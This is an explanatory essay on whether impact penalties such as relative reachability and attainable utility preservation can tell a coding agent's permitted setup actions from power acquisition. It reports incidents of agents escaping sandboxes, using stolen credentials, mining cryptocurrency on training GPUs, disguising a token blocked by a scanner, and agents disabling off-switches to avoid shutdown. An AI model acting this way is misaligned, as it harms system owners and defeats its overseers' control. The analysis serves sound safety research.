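# Telling setup actions from power acquisition with impact and option-value measures

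## Setup, power acquisition and penalties on options

Option-based penalties are a method from AI safety research for making reinforcement learning agents act with restraint. Reinforcement learning shapes an agent's behaviour through reward, a number the agent receives for what it does. An option-based penalty reduces that reward when the agent changes which outcomes or goals it can still reach. The two best-known versions, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP), date from 2018 and 2019, when researchers tried them on agents that pushed crates and vases around small grids. Agents now write and run software on real machines, where they often begin a task by widening their own options.

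Suppose an agent works in a container, a software environment with its own files and programs, separate from the rest of the machine. It has to make a project's tests pass, but they fail because a library is missing. Installing that library in its own workspace is a setup action, meaning a step within the agent's permitted scope that makes the task possible. The permitted scope is what the people responsible for the task and the systems have allowed the agent to use and change. The container also holds a readable file with an administrator's token, a string of characters that a server accepts as proof that a request comes from an administrator. Nobody gave the agent that token for this task, so using it would be power acquisition, which means gaining access, permissions or resources beyond those it was given for the task.

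The install lets the agent run additional programs, and the token lets it change additional servers. Since both add options, can a penalty that depends only on changed options treat them differently?

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agent products on 500 harmless tasks that an agent could finish without exceeding its authority. Three products with permissive default settings overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product and the underlying model. The fourth, which stops to ask before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Deleting the passage of the prompt that spelled out the authorised scope raised Claude Code's rate from 0.0% to 17.1%. Qu and colleagues call this a problem of authorisation, not capability, because an agent can complete the task and still do damage. Their leading example is an agent that deletes the only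 backup of some credentials, which is a loss of options, so these rates do not measure how often an agent would acquire a token.

Two other papers describe cases closer to that of the token. *SNARE* (2026) describes a routine data-migration task in which all four combinations of agent and model leaked production credentials. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) examines the gap between what coding agents are told to do and what their access lets them do. It lists six recurring patterns, drawn from field observations and existing security guidance. In one of them, an agent can read or reuse credentials that are broader or longer-lived than its task requires.

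### States, values and doing nothing

Both penalties use the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process. A state is a full description of the agent's world at one moment. In the container, it includes the files, the installed packages, the running programs and the credentials the agent can reach. An action is one move, here one command. After each action, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the present state and the action. The agent also receives a reward after each action, for example 1 when the tests pass and 0 at every other step.

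The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ. The value V of a state is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can expect to collect from there. If γ is 0.9 and the agent needs three commands to earn a reward of 1 (install the library, build the project, run the tests), the reward comes with the third command, two steps after the first, so the state's value is 0.9² = 0.81.

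The action value Q is the value of taking a given action in a given state and acting as well as possible afterwards. Installing the library has a Q of 0.81, because it is the first step of the best plan. Waiting for one step has a Q of 0.9³, about 0.73, because the same three commands must still follow. Deleting the only copy of the source code has a Q of 0. The same calculation works for goals that nobody has asked the agent to pursue. The attainable utility for any goal is the most reward that the agent could collect from its current state if it pursued that goal.

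Waiting is the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. A penalty on change needs a baseline, the state with which it compares the result of an action. If the baseline is the state after a no-op, the penalty does not count changes that would have happened anyway, such as a colleague's job finishing on the same server. The baseline can also be another state, such as the one in which the agent started.

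With a baseline in place, the reward that the agent receives becomes

task reward − λ × (deviation of the current state from the baseline),

where λ is the penalty weight, the number that multiplies the penalty before it comes off the task reward. Krakovna and colleagues explain its job with two household cases. An agent that has to cross a room can break a vase on the shortest path or spend a little longer going round it. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs. Both breakages are irreversible, and a flat ban on irreversible acts would forbid the omelette however large its reward. A penalty with a suitable weight outweighs the few seconds gained by breaking the vase and does not outweigh the reward for the omelette. It is the balance between reward and penalty that separates the intended effect from the side effect here. Nothing in the deviation itself marks the eggs as intended.

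### Relative reachability

The deviation in RR rests on reachability, written R(x; y), which measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the best route takes N steps, the reachability is a discount factor raised to the power N, averaged over chance. It equals 1 when the agent is already at y and 0 when no route exists. With a discount factor of exactly 1, distance drops out and only the probability of ever arriving remains. The penalty is then

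RR = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max( R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0 ),

where S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. In words: for every state s, work out how much harder it is to reach s from the current state than from the baseline; count a loss at its size and a gain as zero; then average over all states.

Suppose an agent deletes a dataset that has no backup. The world has ten states, all of which the agent can reach from the baseline, and the dataset exists in four of them. After the deletion, the agent can never reach those four. With no discounting, each of them contributes a loss of 1 and the other six contribute 0, so RR is 4/10 = 0.4.

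Krakovna and colleagues built the measure to keep agents from causing irreversible side effects without anyone having to list every possible disruption in advance. In one of their examples, an agent removing a computer virus should not delete files needlessly. Earlier methods checked only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. Under that test, any irreversible step, such as breaking one vase, already incurs the maximum penalty, so further damage adds nothing to it. Krakovna and colleagues' measure averages over all states instead, so the penalty grows with the number of states that the action puts out of reach.

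### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals. An auxiliary goal is a goal that serves only to measure the agent's options; nobody asks the agent to pursue it. Write Qᵢ for the action value under auxiliary goal number i. The AUP penalty for taking action a in state s is

λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op).

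The upper sum measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. The vertical bars make a rise count as much as a fall of the same size. The lower sum is the agent's total ability after a no-op, and dividing by it removes the arbitrary units. For example, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would multiply both sums by ten and leave the penalty unchanged.

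The deleted dataset also illustrates this formula. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to analyse the dataset and another is to compile a program so large that it needs the disk space. The two action values are 0.55 and 0.45 after a no-op, and 0 and 0.50 after the deletion. The first falls by 0.55 and the second rises by 0.05, so the changes add up to 0.60 in absolute value. The denominator is the sum of the no-op values, 1.00. With a weight of 0.5, the agent loses 0.30 of reward.

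Designers may need to correct a reward function many times as they watch the agent and notice mistakes. Turner and colleagues worried that the agent could meanwhile wreck equipment that the right goal requires, so that the correction would come too late. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody can yet specify it, and people should stay able to make corrections. The second requirement is why gains in ability are penalized as well as losses. An agent that hides from its operators to escape a shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal than it would be when switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding.

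Turner and colleagues argue that preserving arbitrary abilities should also preserve the one that matters, because abilities tend to rise and fall together. In their grid experiments, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that when he wrote the paper, he had intuitions about this link but no formal account of it.

When Krakovna and colleagues revised their paper after AUP appeared, they put RR and AUP in one family of penalties. Naiff and Goel (2023) write both in the same notation in *Low-impact agency*. Each penalty in the family takes a collection of things worth reaching, values each of them from the baseline and from the current state, and summarises the differences. RR uses all the states and counts only decreases in value, whereas AUP uses a set of reward functions and counts both decreases and increases.

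### Turner's conjecture about power

Turner later gave AUP a larger purpose. He conjectured that unaligned goals tend to have catastrophic optimal policies because of incentives to seek power. A goal is unaligned if the best way to pursue it is not what people want. Power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and a catastrophe destroys many agents' ability to get what they want. If catastrophes result from power-seeking, an agent with no incentive to gain power has little incentive to cause one, even if its designers never specified the right goal. Penalizing gains in ability would be a way to remove that incentive. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore introduces AUP as part of an attempt to build agents that have limited impact and do not autonomously seek power.

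Turner lists several exceptions to the conjecture. An unaligned goal may be harmless if the agent serves it best by doing nothing. A goal of hurting people is catastrophic even if the agent doesn't seek power. An AI system could also cause a disaster by mismanaging a power grid, without seeking power. But the argument for the penalty requires only that when unaligned goals do lead to catastrophe, they usually do so through power-seeking.

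Philosophers dispute the underlying idea that power is useful for most goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reports that Gallow and Thorstad find the existing arguments for it inadequate. He finds some truth in the idea but thinks its use is limited, because an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give without information about its goals. The idea is more predictive when absolute or nearly absolute power is within the agent's reach. An access token for one company's servers gives far less power than that, so the idea supports penalising large seizures of control better than it supports penalising a coding agent's everyday choices.

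Turner had also become less hopeful by the time of the AXRP interview. He expected that even if researchers found the right way to control how much impact an agent could have, competition would push companies to allow too much. He has since added that it is a mistake to treat reward as a statement of the agent's goal, because reward affects a model by changing what it learns in training. This weakens any argument that penalizing a behavior in the reward is enough to leave the trained agent with no motive for it.

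### Empowerment and permission

A third measure of options, empowerment, comes from information theory. It measures, in bits, how much an agent's actions can determine future states. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) defines it as the capacity of the channel from actions to future states. When the effects of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses of events the agent can bring about, so eight possible courses give 3 bits.

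Empowerment measures an agent's control over its environment without reference to goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, present it as a proxy for preparedness, in the sense that owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one even when there is no bottle to open. Agents were originally meant to increase it. Other researchers considered having agents minimise it, reasoning that greater control leads to larger side effects. Turner and colleagues objected that the result depends too much on how the designer happens to encode the actions.

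The RR and AUP formulas use states, the probabilities of moving between them, and goals. Neither measure was designed to account for permission, and the permitted scope is not an input. Naiff and Goel call both measures indexical, meaning that they measure what the agent itself can attain. Permission can therefore affect the penalty only if it coincides with a difference in what the agent can reach, or if a designer writes it into the states or goals.

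## Labelling the actions the penalty must separate

To test whether permitted and unpermitted actions differ in what they let an agent reach, a designer needs a list of actions that are already labelled. The labels have to be based on what the agent is permitted to do, because setup and power acquisition often use identical commands. For example, `pip install numpy` adds a numerical library to a Python installation. In the agent's own container, this is a setup action. On a laboratory's shared server, where only the administrator may install software, the same command gives the agent unauthorized control over what other people's programs load.

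A command's success doesn't determine its label either, because access controls may allow much more than the operators intended. A server accepts a valid token from anyone who holds it, and every program on the machine can open a carelessly stored file. A usable statement of scope therefore names the machines, accounts and networks the agent may use, what it may change there, and for what purpose.

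### Permission and necessity

Much of what counts here as power acquisition has an older name in computer security, privilege escalation. Escalation is vertical when an ordinary user gains the rights of root, the account that can change anything on a machine, and horizontal when a user gets into the files of another user of the same rank. It can also be indirect, when a program with few rights induces a more privileged program (a "confused deputy") to act for it, or when two programs pool their permissions to do what neither could do alone.

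Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, extend the term "privilege escalation" to agents built on language models. They define T as the smallest set of actions that fulfils a user's request. An action is a tool call or a message to another agent, including its arguments, so the same command with a different target is a different action. An agent escalates its privileges whenever it takes an action that is not in T.

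This definition classifies actions by whether the task needs them, not by whether they fall within the scope people permitted. Suppose the agent adds a code formatter to its own workspace, although the task doesn't require one. The install counts as escalation because it is outside T, even though it is harmless and within the permitted scope. Now suppose the agent can finish its task only by using the administrator's token. Any set of actions that finishes the task then includes using the token, so that use doesn't count as escalation unless the user's intent also covers limits on how to do the work. Labels based on necessity could therefore lead a designer to look for a penalty that suppresses harmless installs and fails to suppress some thefts.

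Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T is "oracle-defined", meaning that someone who already knows the right solution would have to supply it. Usually nobody knows the solution in advance. The permitted scope is easier to obtain, since people can list the machines and accounts an agent may use without knowing how it will solve the task. Ji and colleagues also limit their study by assuming that agents escalate only when an adversary prompts them. This assumption suits a defence against malicious instructions, but the developers in the following cases reported no such adversary.

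### What agents were allowed and what they took

ROME is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to do software work with tools. Its developers let it run code in a sandbox, an environment meant to be closed off from other systems, and set aside graphics processors (GPUs) for the training. According to *Let It Flow* (2025), ROME opened a remote-access channel from a cloud machine to an outside address and diverted GPU capacity to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed for the tasks.

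The first warning came from a cloud provider's firewall. The team suspected a faulty configuration or an intruder until it matched the firewall's timestamps with episodes in which the agent was running code. This is the developers' own account and doesn't count the episodes, so it is better evidence that such actions occur in training than of how often they do. The mining is easy to label because it was unnecessary and unpermitted. But the agent already had access to the GPUs and lacked only permission to use them for mining.

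A much larger case began with permission to install packages. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a prepared target program. Each agent was free to attack one target through one specified vulnerability and to install packages from an internal repository. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the repository instead, and how about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI agents.)

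According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the public internet and found 14 Hugging Face user credentials there. They then ran code on 41 of the company's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories. All of this was outside the scope, and most of it greatly extended what the agents could do.

The messages are harder to classify by access alone. OpenAI had given its agents shared credentials so that they could fetch packages. In May, agents in earlier training runs used the same credentials to leave one another notes, and OpenAI found that they exploited no vulnerability. METR likewise found that the July agents could post messages with only the permissions needed to install packages. The agents used a valid credential on the right repository, but for a purpose outside the scope. They gained the help of hundreds of other agents,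 a resource nobody had given them.

Some agents recognised the limit. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Such remarks show that an agent could work out the scope from its instructions. METR looked for them in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to sift the material, so they can't be used to reliably estimate what share of agents knowingly exceeded the scope.

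The incident also shows why necessity is a poor basis for labelling actions. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability, so many agents had no permitted way to succeed. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so the attack was unnecessary even for cheating, but an agent that believed in the check could have judged it necessary. A label based on the permitted scope would be the same whether or not the attack was necessary.

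Instructions can also conflict. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long-running work that OpenAI told to post its benchmark results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions called for a public submission on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and then made the public submission. The people responsible for the task had ruled out GitHub, and the operators had blocked outside access, so the benchmark's instructions could not authorize the submission or the outside network access the model took to make it.

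OpenAI later replayed some earlier situations with new safeguards, which still missed some incidents, all of low severity. For example, without a good reason, the model logged in to other computing environments belonging to its user and tried to enter some belonging to other employees. It also started a helper session with wider permissions than the job needed. Those extra permissions would make the session count as escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition. Whether it is power acquisition depends on whether the user had allowed them.

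METR has documented 44 incidents involving AI agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The incidents include faked results as well as escapes from test environments, so only some of them involve power acquisition.

### The matched pairs

A matched pair is two actions that involve similar operations, one within the permitted scope and one outside it. The table has seven pairs, and the last three come from the incidents above.

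| Operation | Setup action | Power acquisition | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a package | In the agent's own workspace | On a shared host, without its administrator's consent | Whose installation it is |
| Log in with a token | With the token supplied for the task | With an administrator's token found in a file | Whether the owner gave the agent that token |
| Run a command as root | Inside a disposable container | On the machine that hosts the container | Which system the operators handed over |
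| Download a file | From the allowed package mirror | From an outside server that the rules exclude | Which networks the rules allow |
| Send a request to the package repository | To install a package | To exchange messages with other agents | What the credential is for |
| Log in to another machine | To one assigned to the job | To another employee's | Whose machine it is |
| Run a program on the GPUs | The assigned training job | A cryptocurrency miner | What the GPUs are for |

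An option-based penalty has more to measure in some pairs than in others. Root inside a disposable container controls only that container, and only until someone deletes it, while root on the host controls every container on the machine. The broader permission also gives the agent more control, so the penalty may rank the two correctly. In the GPU pair, both programs run on the same processors, and the agent could have started either one from the beginning. The miner earns money, but that affects the penalty only if the designer's states or auxiliary goals include something that money helps with.

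The token pair can mislead a designer. If the supplied token opens one folder and the administrator's token opens every server, a penalty may rank them correctly only because the administrator's token gives broader access. A stricter test uses two tokens with identical rights, one supplied for the task and one found in a file. If everything else is equal, a penalty that depends only on access must give both the same score. To separate them, the designer would have to add a term that penalizes using a token without permission.

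Both versions belong on the list. With only the looser one, the designer could think the penalty responds to permission when it is responding to broad rights. The stricter one alone would not show how useful the penalty is in systems where unpermitted access usually carries broader rights.

Because the penalty is applied at each step, the label must also apply to a particular step. In the token case, the agent lists a directory, opens a file and logs in. If its scope includes reading the directory, the login gets the label because that is when the agent uses access nobody gave it. A penalty might already rise when the agent opens the file, so the designer should record the scores for the whole sequence.

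The label does not depend on harm. One agent in the Hugging Face attack realised that a key it held could reboot or delete the company's machines, and decided not to do so. But according to METR, it kept using its stolen credentials. Its restraint limited the damage, but it still had access that nobody had given it. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. Stopping those processes would have been destructive, but the model would have gained nothing from it.

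### Cases that need a decision first

Installing a package often runs a script that comes with it, with the rights of whoever started the install. If the agent installs the package as an ordinary user in its own workspace, the script can do little elsewhere. If the agent runs the same command as root on a shared machine, perhaps with the same intention, the script can change system settings or create an account, possibly without the agent's knowledge.

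RR and AUP depend on the resulting state, so the designer should label the result too. The install is a setup action if the script changes only what the scope covers. If it leaves the agent with rights over the whole machine, it is power acquisition, and the designer should note that the agent may not have sought those rights. If the script sends a password to the package's author, it is a security breach but not power acquisition by the agent, because only the author gains access. *Let It Flow* describes how ROME's developers prepared for related dangers by planting malicious files and vulnerable dependencies in otherwise harmless coding tasks, then training the model on safe ways through them.

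Other tasks require administrator rights. An agent replacing expired security certificates on all of a company's servers, for example, needs those rights on every server. If the people responsible grant them for the job, using them is a setup action, even though it may widen the agent's options more than most of the thefts on the list would. But creating a permanent account for itself with the same rights would be power acquisition, because the agent would keep its access after the job ended.

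The hardest case to label is a series of permitted steps that together exceed the scope. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this among the features that distinguish attacks on agents, since combining authorised actions can cause harm even if no single action is harmful. Suppose an agent may read a customer database and may also send requests to a public website. Either step can be part of its job, but if it copies the database into a request, it moves the data somewhere nobody authorised.

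OpenAI describes a long-running model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the computer running an evaluation. When a scanner blocked its access token, the model disguised the token and carried on. OpenAI says each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The designer therefore has to label the sequence as well as its steps. The permitted sequence paired with it should have the same number of steps, because a penalty applied at every step can grow simply because a sequence is longer. Ready-made examples may be scarce, as Chu found no benchmark for threats that build up across several sessions among the 116 papers in the survey.

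If the scope doesn't cover an action, the people responsible for the task and the systems have to decide how to label it, and they should do so before anyone computes a penalty. Otherwise the designer may be tempted to call an action harmless because it scored low, which would make the comparison circular. They should leave any pair whose label they can't agree on off the list.

### The test

For each pair, the designer computes the penalty for both actions using the same starting state and baseline. The unpermitted action must receive the higher penalty. If both actions receive the same penalty, the penalty fails on that pair, because no weight can make it discourage one action more than the other.

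A penalty can order the actions in each pair correctly and still fail, because one weight applies to everything the agent does. Suppose that, before weighting, using the supplied token scores 0.1 and using the found token scores 0.3. In another pair, the permitted certificate job scores 0.4 and the same work on servers outside the task scores 0.6. Both pairs are in the right order, but if all four actions bring the agent the same benefit, any weight high enough to deter it from using the found token will also deter it from the certificate job.

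When the benefits are equal, every setup action must therefore score below every act of power acquisition, with a gap wide enough for a single weight to deter power acquisition without deterring setup. How wide the gap must be depends on the task rewards. The setup actions most likely to score too high are legitimate administrator's work, and the acts of power acquisition most likely to score too low are unpermitted uses of things the agent can already reach, such as the GPUs.

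## Choosing whether gained options count, and compared with what

A penalty can't deter an action that it scores at zero. Whether it gives a stolen token a nonzero score depends on its direction (whether it counts only lost options or gained ones too) and its baseline (what it compares those options with). RR and AUP originally differed on both, and experiments suggest that these design choices account for much of the difference in how agents behave under the two penalties.

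### Losses only, or gains as well

A decrease-only penalty such as RR does not penalize gained options. Installing a library in the agent's own workspace usually removes nothing that the agent could reach before, and the same is true of logging in with an administrator's token that the agent found. Both actions score 0, so the penalty fails to distinguish setup from power acquisition.

A penalty that counts only lost options can even rank a pair of actions in the wrong order. Suppose the install overwrites an older version of the library that the agent can't get back. The agent would be penalized for the options it lost in the install but not for the login, so the penalty would discourage setup but not the theft.

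An absolute penalty, such as AUP, applies to both actions because both change what the agent can achieve. Its size depends on how large the change is, regardless of its purpose. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) accepts the same limitation. It measures an AI adviser's power by how far the adviser can shift outcomes from what a person would bring about unaided, so the capacity to derail someone counts the same as the capacity to help. That is appropriate for measuring a threat, but it's a drawback for an agent that must extend its abilities to do its job. Krakovna and colleagues similarly warn that absolute penalties can impede desirable change more than decrease-only penalties do.

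*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) illustrates the problem using the example of a chemical plant, where an AI system is rewarded for production and penalized for the total mass of waste. The system therefore prefers a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the weight of the penalty doesn't help, because the system shuts the plant down if the weight is high and keeps using the toxic reaction if it is low.

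A coding agent that needs a compiled program could face the same choice. It could install a full set of compilers, which would let it build many other things, or use a stolen token that opens a single folder containing the finished program. If the compilers add more to its options, an absolute penalty favours using the stolen token.

Recent methods still differ on whether to penalize gains as well as losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalizes only negative effects. Overman and Bayati's *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts AUP to language-model agents and still penalizes absolute change from a default-action baseline. A penalty has to count gains to deter a theft that destroys nothing, and the designer must then find another way to avoid penalizing the installs.

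### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state. Its weakness is that the world also changes without the agent. If a server deletes old logs every night, logs that were reachable at the start are gone the next morning. The penalty counts that loss against the agent unless it stops the deletion, which gives it a reason to interfere with a process it isn't responsible for. An absolute penalty would also apply if an administrator gave the agent permissions it hadn't asked for.

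In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, when the task reward is removed and only the term meant to limit side effects remains, any other behaviour scores better than the default course of action. Their method rewards an agent for staying able to carry out a possible later task, and they use a two-state example to show why it needs a baseline. By default the world moves from state A to state B and can't return, but the agent can hold it at A, from which both states remain reachable. Without a baseline, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the agent does better by holding the world at A unless a later task is at least 100 times as likely to require B as to require A.

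Comparing the agent with one that has done nothing since the start removes this incentive. Under this inaction baseline, the logs disappear in both cases, so the agent incurs no penalty for their loss. Krakovna and colleagues prove that their method, with this baseline, never rewards interference when the effects of actions are certain. In that case, it also creates the same incentives as RR.

The inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the robot keeps incurring a penalty for differing from the baseline as long as the vase is intact. It can avoid this by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a coding agent might repair a project, collect its reward when the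 tests pass, and then restore the broken code.

Some offsetting is useful, though. Lindner and colleagues distinguish between undoing the result of a task, such as the rescued vase, and undoing a step that only served the task, such as closing a door after going out. Giving back administrator rights at the end of a job is the second kind. An absolute penalty with the inaction baseline encourages the agent to give them back, because it is penalized at every step for access it would not otherwise have had.

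Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to stop offsetting. It compares each action with a no-op at the same step, so the agent is penalized for a change only once, when it makes it. Once the robot has rescued the vase, waiting would leave it intact, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back. But after an agent has logged in with stolen administrator access, a no-op also leaves it logged in, so it can keep the access without further penalty.

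*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact, not a standard for judging performance. Doing nothing may not even be safe. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would lead to a crash, so the stepwise baseline would not penalize the agent for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an agent has taken a database offline partway through an upgrade, waiting leaves it offline.

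### Delayed effects

A comparison one step ahead can miss effects that take longer. Turner and colleagues show how much it can miss with an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The only auxiliary goal pays 1 for each step on which the agent is on. If the agent disables the switch at once, it stays on indefinitely. With a discount factor of 0.996, the attainable utility is

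1 + 0.996 + 0.996² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250.

Turner and colleagues calculate the comparison value as 0.996 × 250 = 249. It is this high, even though an agent that does nothing shuts down, because attainable utility allows for the best plan after the no-op, and the agent can still disable the switch at the second step. The penalty before scaling is therefore only 1, whereas comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. If the agent also collects the auxiliary reward during the step it waits, both values are 250 and the penalty is zero. Dividing the penalty of 1 by the no-op value of 249 and multiplying by a weight of 0.67 gives about 0.003, which is negligible beside a task reward of 1.

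A rollout fixes this by simulating what happens if the agent keeps waiting. In one simulation, the agent disables the switch and then takes no-ops until step 9. In the other, it takes only no-ops until step 9. The agent is still on in the first simulation but has shut down in the second, so the difference in attainable utility is now 250.

Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at that one later step, and can miss anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted average over all later steps:

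rollout value = (1 − γ) × (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …),

where V₀ is the value of the state before any waiting, V₁ its value after one no-op, and so on. They calculate this for the state after the action and for the baseline state, then apply the penalty to the difference.

A rollout detects when the agent disables the off-switch, because the opportunity to do so expires while the agent waits. A token in a readable file and the package mirror may both still be available after nine no-ops, so the rollout adds little to the measured gain from using them now. Even when gains count, the agent may therefore receive only a small penalty for a theft it could commit at any time.

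Rollouts also mishandle tasks that take several steps. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Krakovna (posting as Vika, 2020) describes an agent that speeds up on a road with a red light and a pedestrian ahead. If the agent then did nothing, it would hit the pedestrian, so it is penalized for that predicted collision as soon as it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. By the time it reaches the light, driving on is the default, and the penalty gives it no reason to stop. Lindner and colleagues object that such a rollout lets an agent jump but gives it no chance to plan its landing. Many installs raise the same problem. An agent may have to stop a service, replace a library and restart the service, but in a rollout after the first command, the service stays down.

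For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues recommend starting the baseline at the beginning of the episode in their paper on future tasks. To prevent unwanted offsetting, Krakovna's post proposes rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt would then lose reward. If that isn't feasible and rewards are rare, the designer can restart the inaction baseline from the current state each time the agent receives a reward.

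Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to the continuing reward. It could be high enough to make the agent ignore harm that follows completion, and some tasks have no distinct state in which they are complete. The reward also gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because shutdown would end it. This last objection matters most here, because one purpose of penalizing gains was to remove that reason.

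### What the gridworlds tested

Turner and colleagues tested these choices on five small grids, each built around one kind of mistake. The mistakes were wedging a crate into a corner, bumping into a pacing person, disabling the agent's off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet moving towards a person. The agent had up to 20 steps and earned 1 for completing the task. A performance score hidden from the agent subtracted 2 for the mistake. In the off-switch grid, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch, so the best outcome was to leave the task unfinished.

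AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals, a weight of 0.67 and a discount factor of 0.996. The one-step version and the agent without a penalty learned by trial and error. The other agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

| Agent | Counts gains? | Baseline | Grids failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Stepwise, with rollouts | None |
| Decrease-only AUP | No | Stepwise, with rollouts | Off-switch |
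| One-step AUP | Yes | Stepwise, no rollouts | Off-switch |
| Inaction AUP | Yes | Inaction throughout | Vase |
| Starting-state AUP | Yes | Starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| RR | No | Inaction throughout | Off-switch, vase |
| No penalty | – | – | Crate, person, off-switch |

Decrease-only AUP gives the clearest evidence about the effect of counting gains, because it differs from full AUP only in ignoring them. It disabled the off-switch, since avoiding shutdown doesn't reduce any auxiliary value. RR did the same, but it also had a different baseline and a weight of 0.2, so its failures can't be attributed to one cause. Turner and colleagues expected RR to pass all five grids if it counted gains as well as losses and used the stepwise baseline, but they did not test that version.

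Krakovna and colleagues compared the combinations more systematically, averaging each over 20 random seeds. They crossed the three baselines with RR, attainable utility and a simpler test of whether the baseline state was still reachable. They also varied the discounting and whether gains counted. For each penalty in each grid, they tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a performance measure hidden from the agent. Choosing weights this way favours every penalty, because designers often have no such measure in practice.

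The baselines produced the expected mistakes. In one grid, a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the sushi. Agents under RR and attainable utility took the sushi off the belt with the starting-state baseline, but left it alone almost every time with either inaction baseline. In the vase grid, every penalty that counted gains led to offsetting with the inaction baseline, and none did with the stepwise baseline. Undiscounted, decrease-only RR avoided offsetting even with the inaction baseline. It doesn't penalise taking the vase off the belt, which is reversible, so the agent had nothing to offset.

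Counting gains made the same difference in an off-switch grid based on Turner and colleagues'. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the decrease-only versions of RR and attainable utility and left it alone under the absolute versions. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise baseline in this grid, because their method for computing rollouts assumed that actions had certain effects, which was not true there. The difference between the versions disappeared in another grid, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The benefit of counting gains therefore depends partly on how the designer models shutdown.

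The two studies got different results with the starting-state baseline. Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, but in Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, every penalty that used this baseline kept the agent from doing so. Krakovna and colleagues think this is probably because disabling the switch is irreversible. The weights may also have contributed, since Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent left the switch alone only at weights above 1, whereas Krakovna and colleagues could choose weights as high as 300.

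Neither study tested whether a penalty can separate setup from power acquisition, because no environment in either paper had both a harmless gain in options and a harmful one. Such a test would need a grid with both, for example a key to the agent's own toolbox and a key to somebody else's storeroom.

The closest evidence comes from two separate grids. In one, AUP allowed the agent to rescue a vase, which preserved options that would otherwise have been lost. In the other, at the same weight, AUP deterred the agent from disabling its off-switch. But the task reward directly rewarded the rescue, and shutdown removes all of the agent's options while a broken vase removes only some. The gain AUP allowed was therefore much smaller than the one it prevented, and neither grid tests a case where the gain to be prevented is the smaller of the two.

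## Working out the penalties for an install and a token grab

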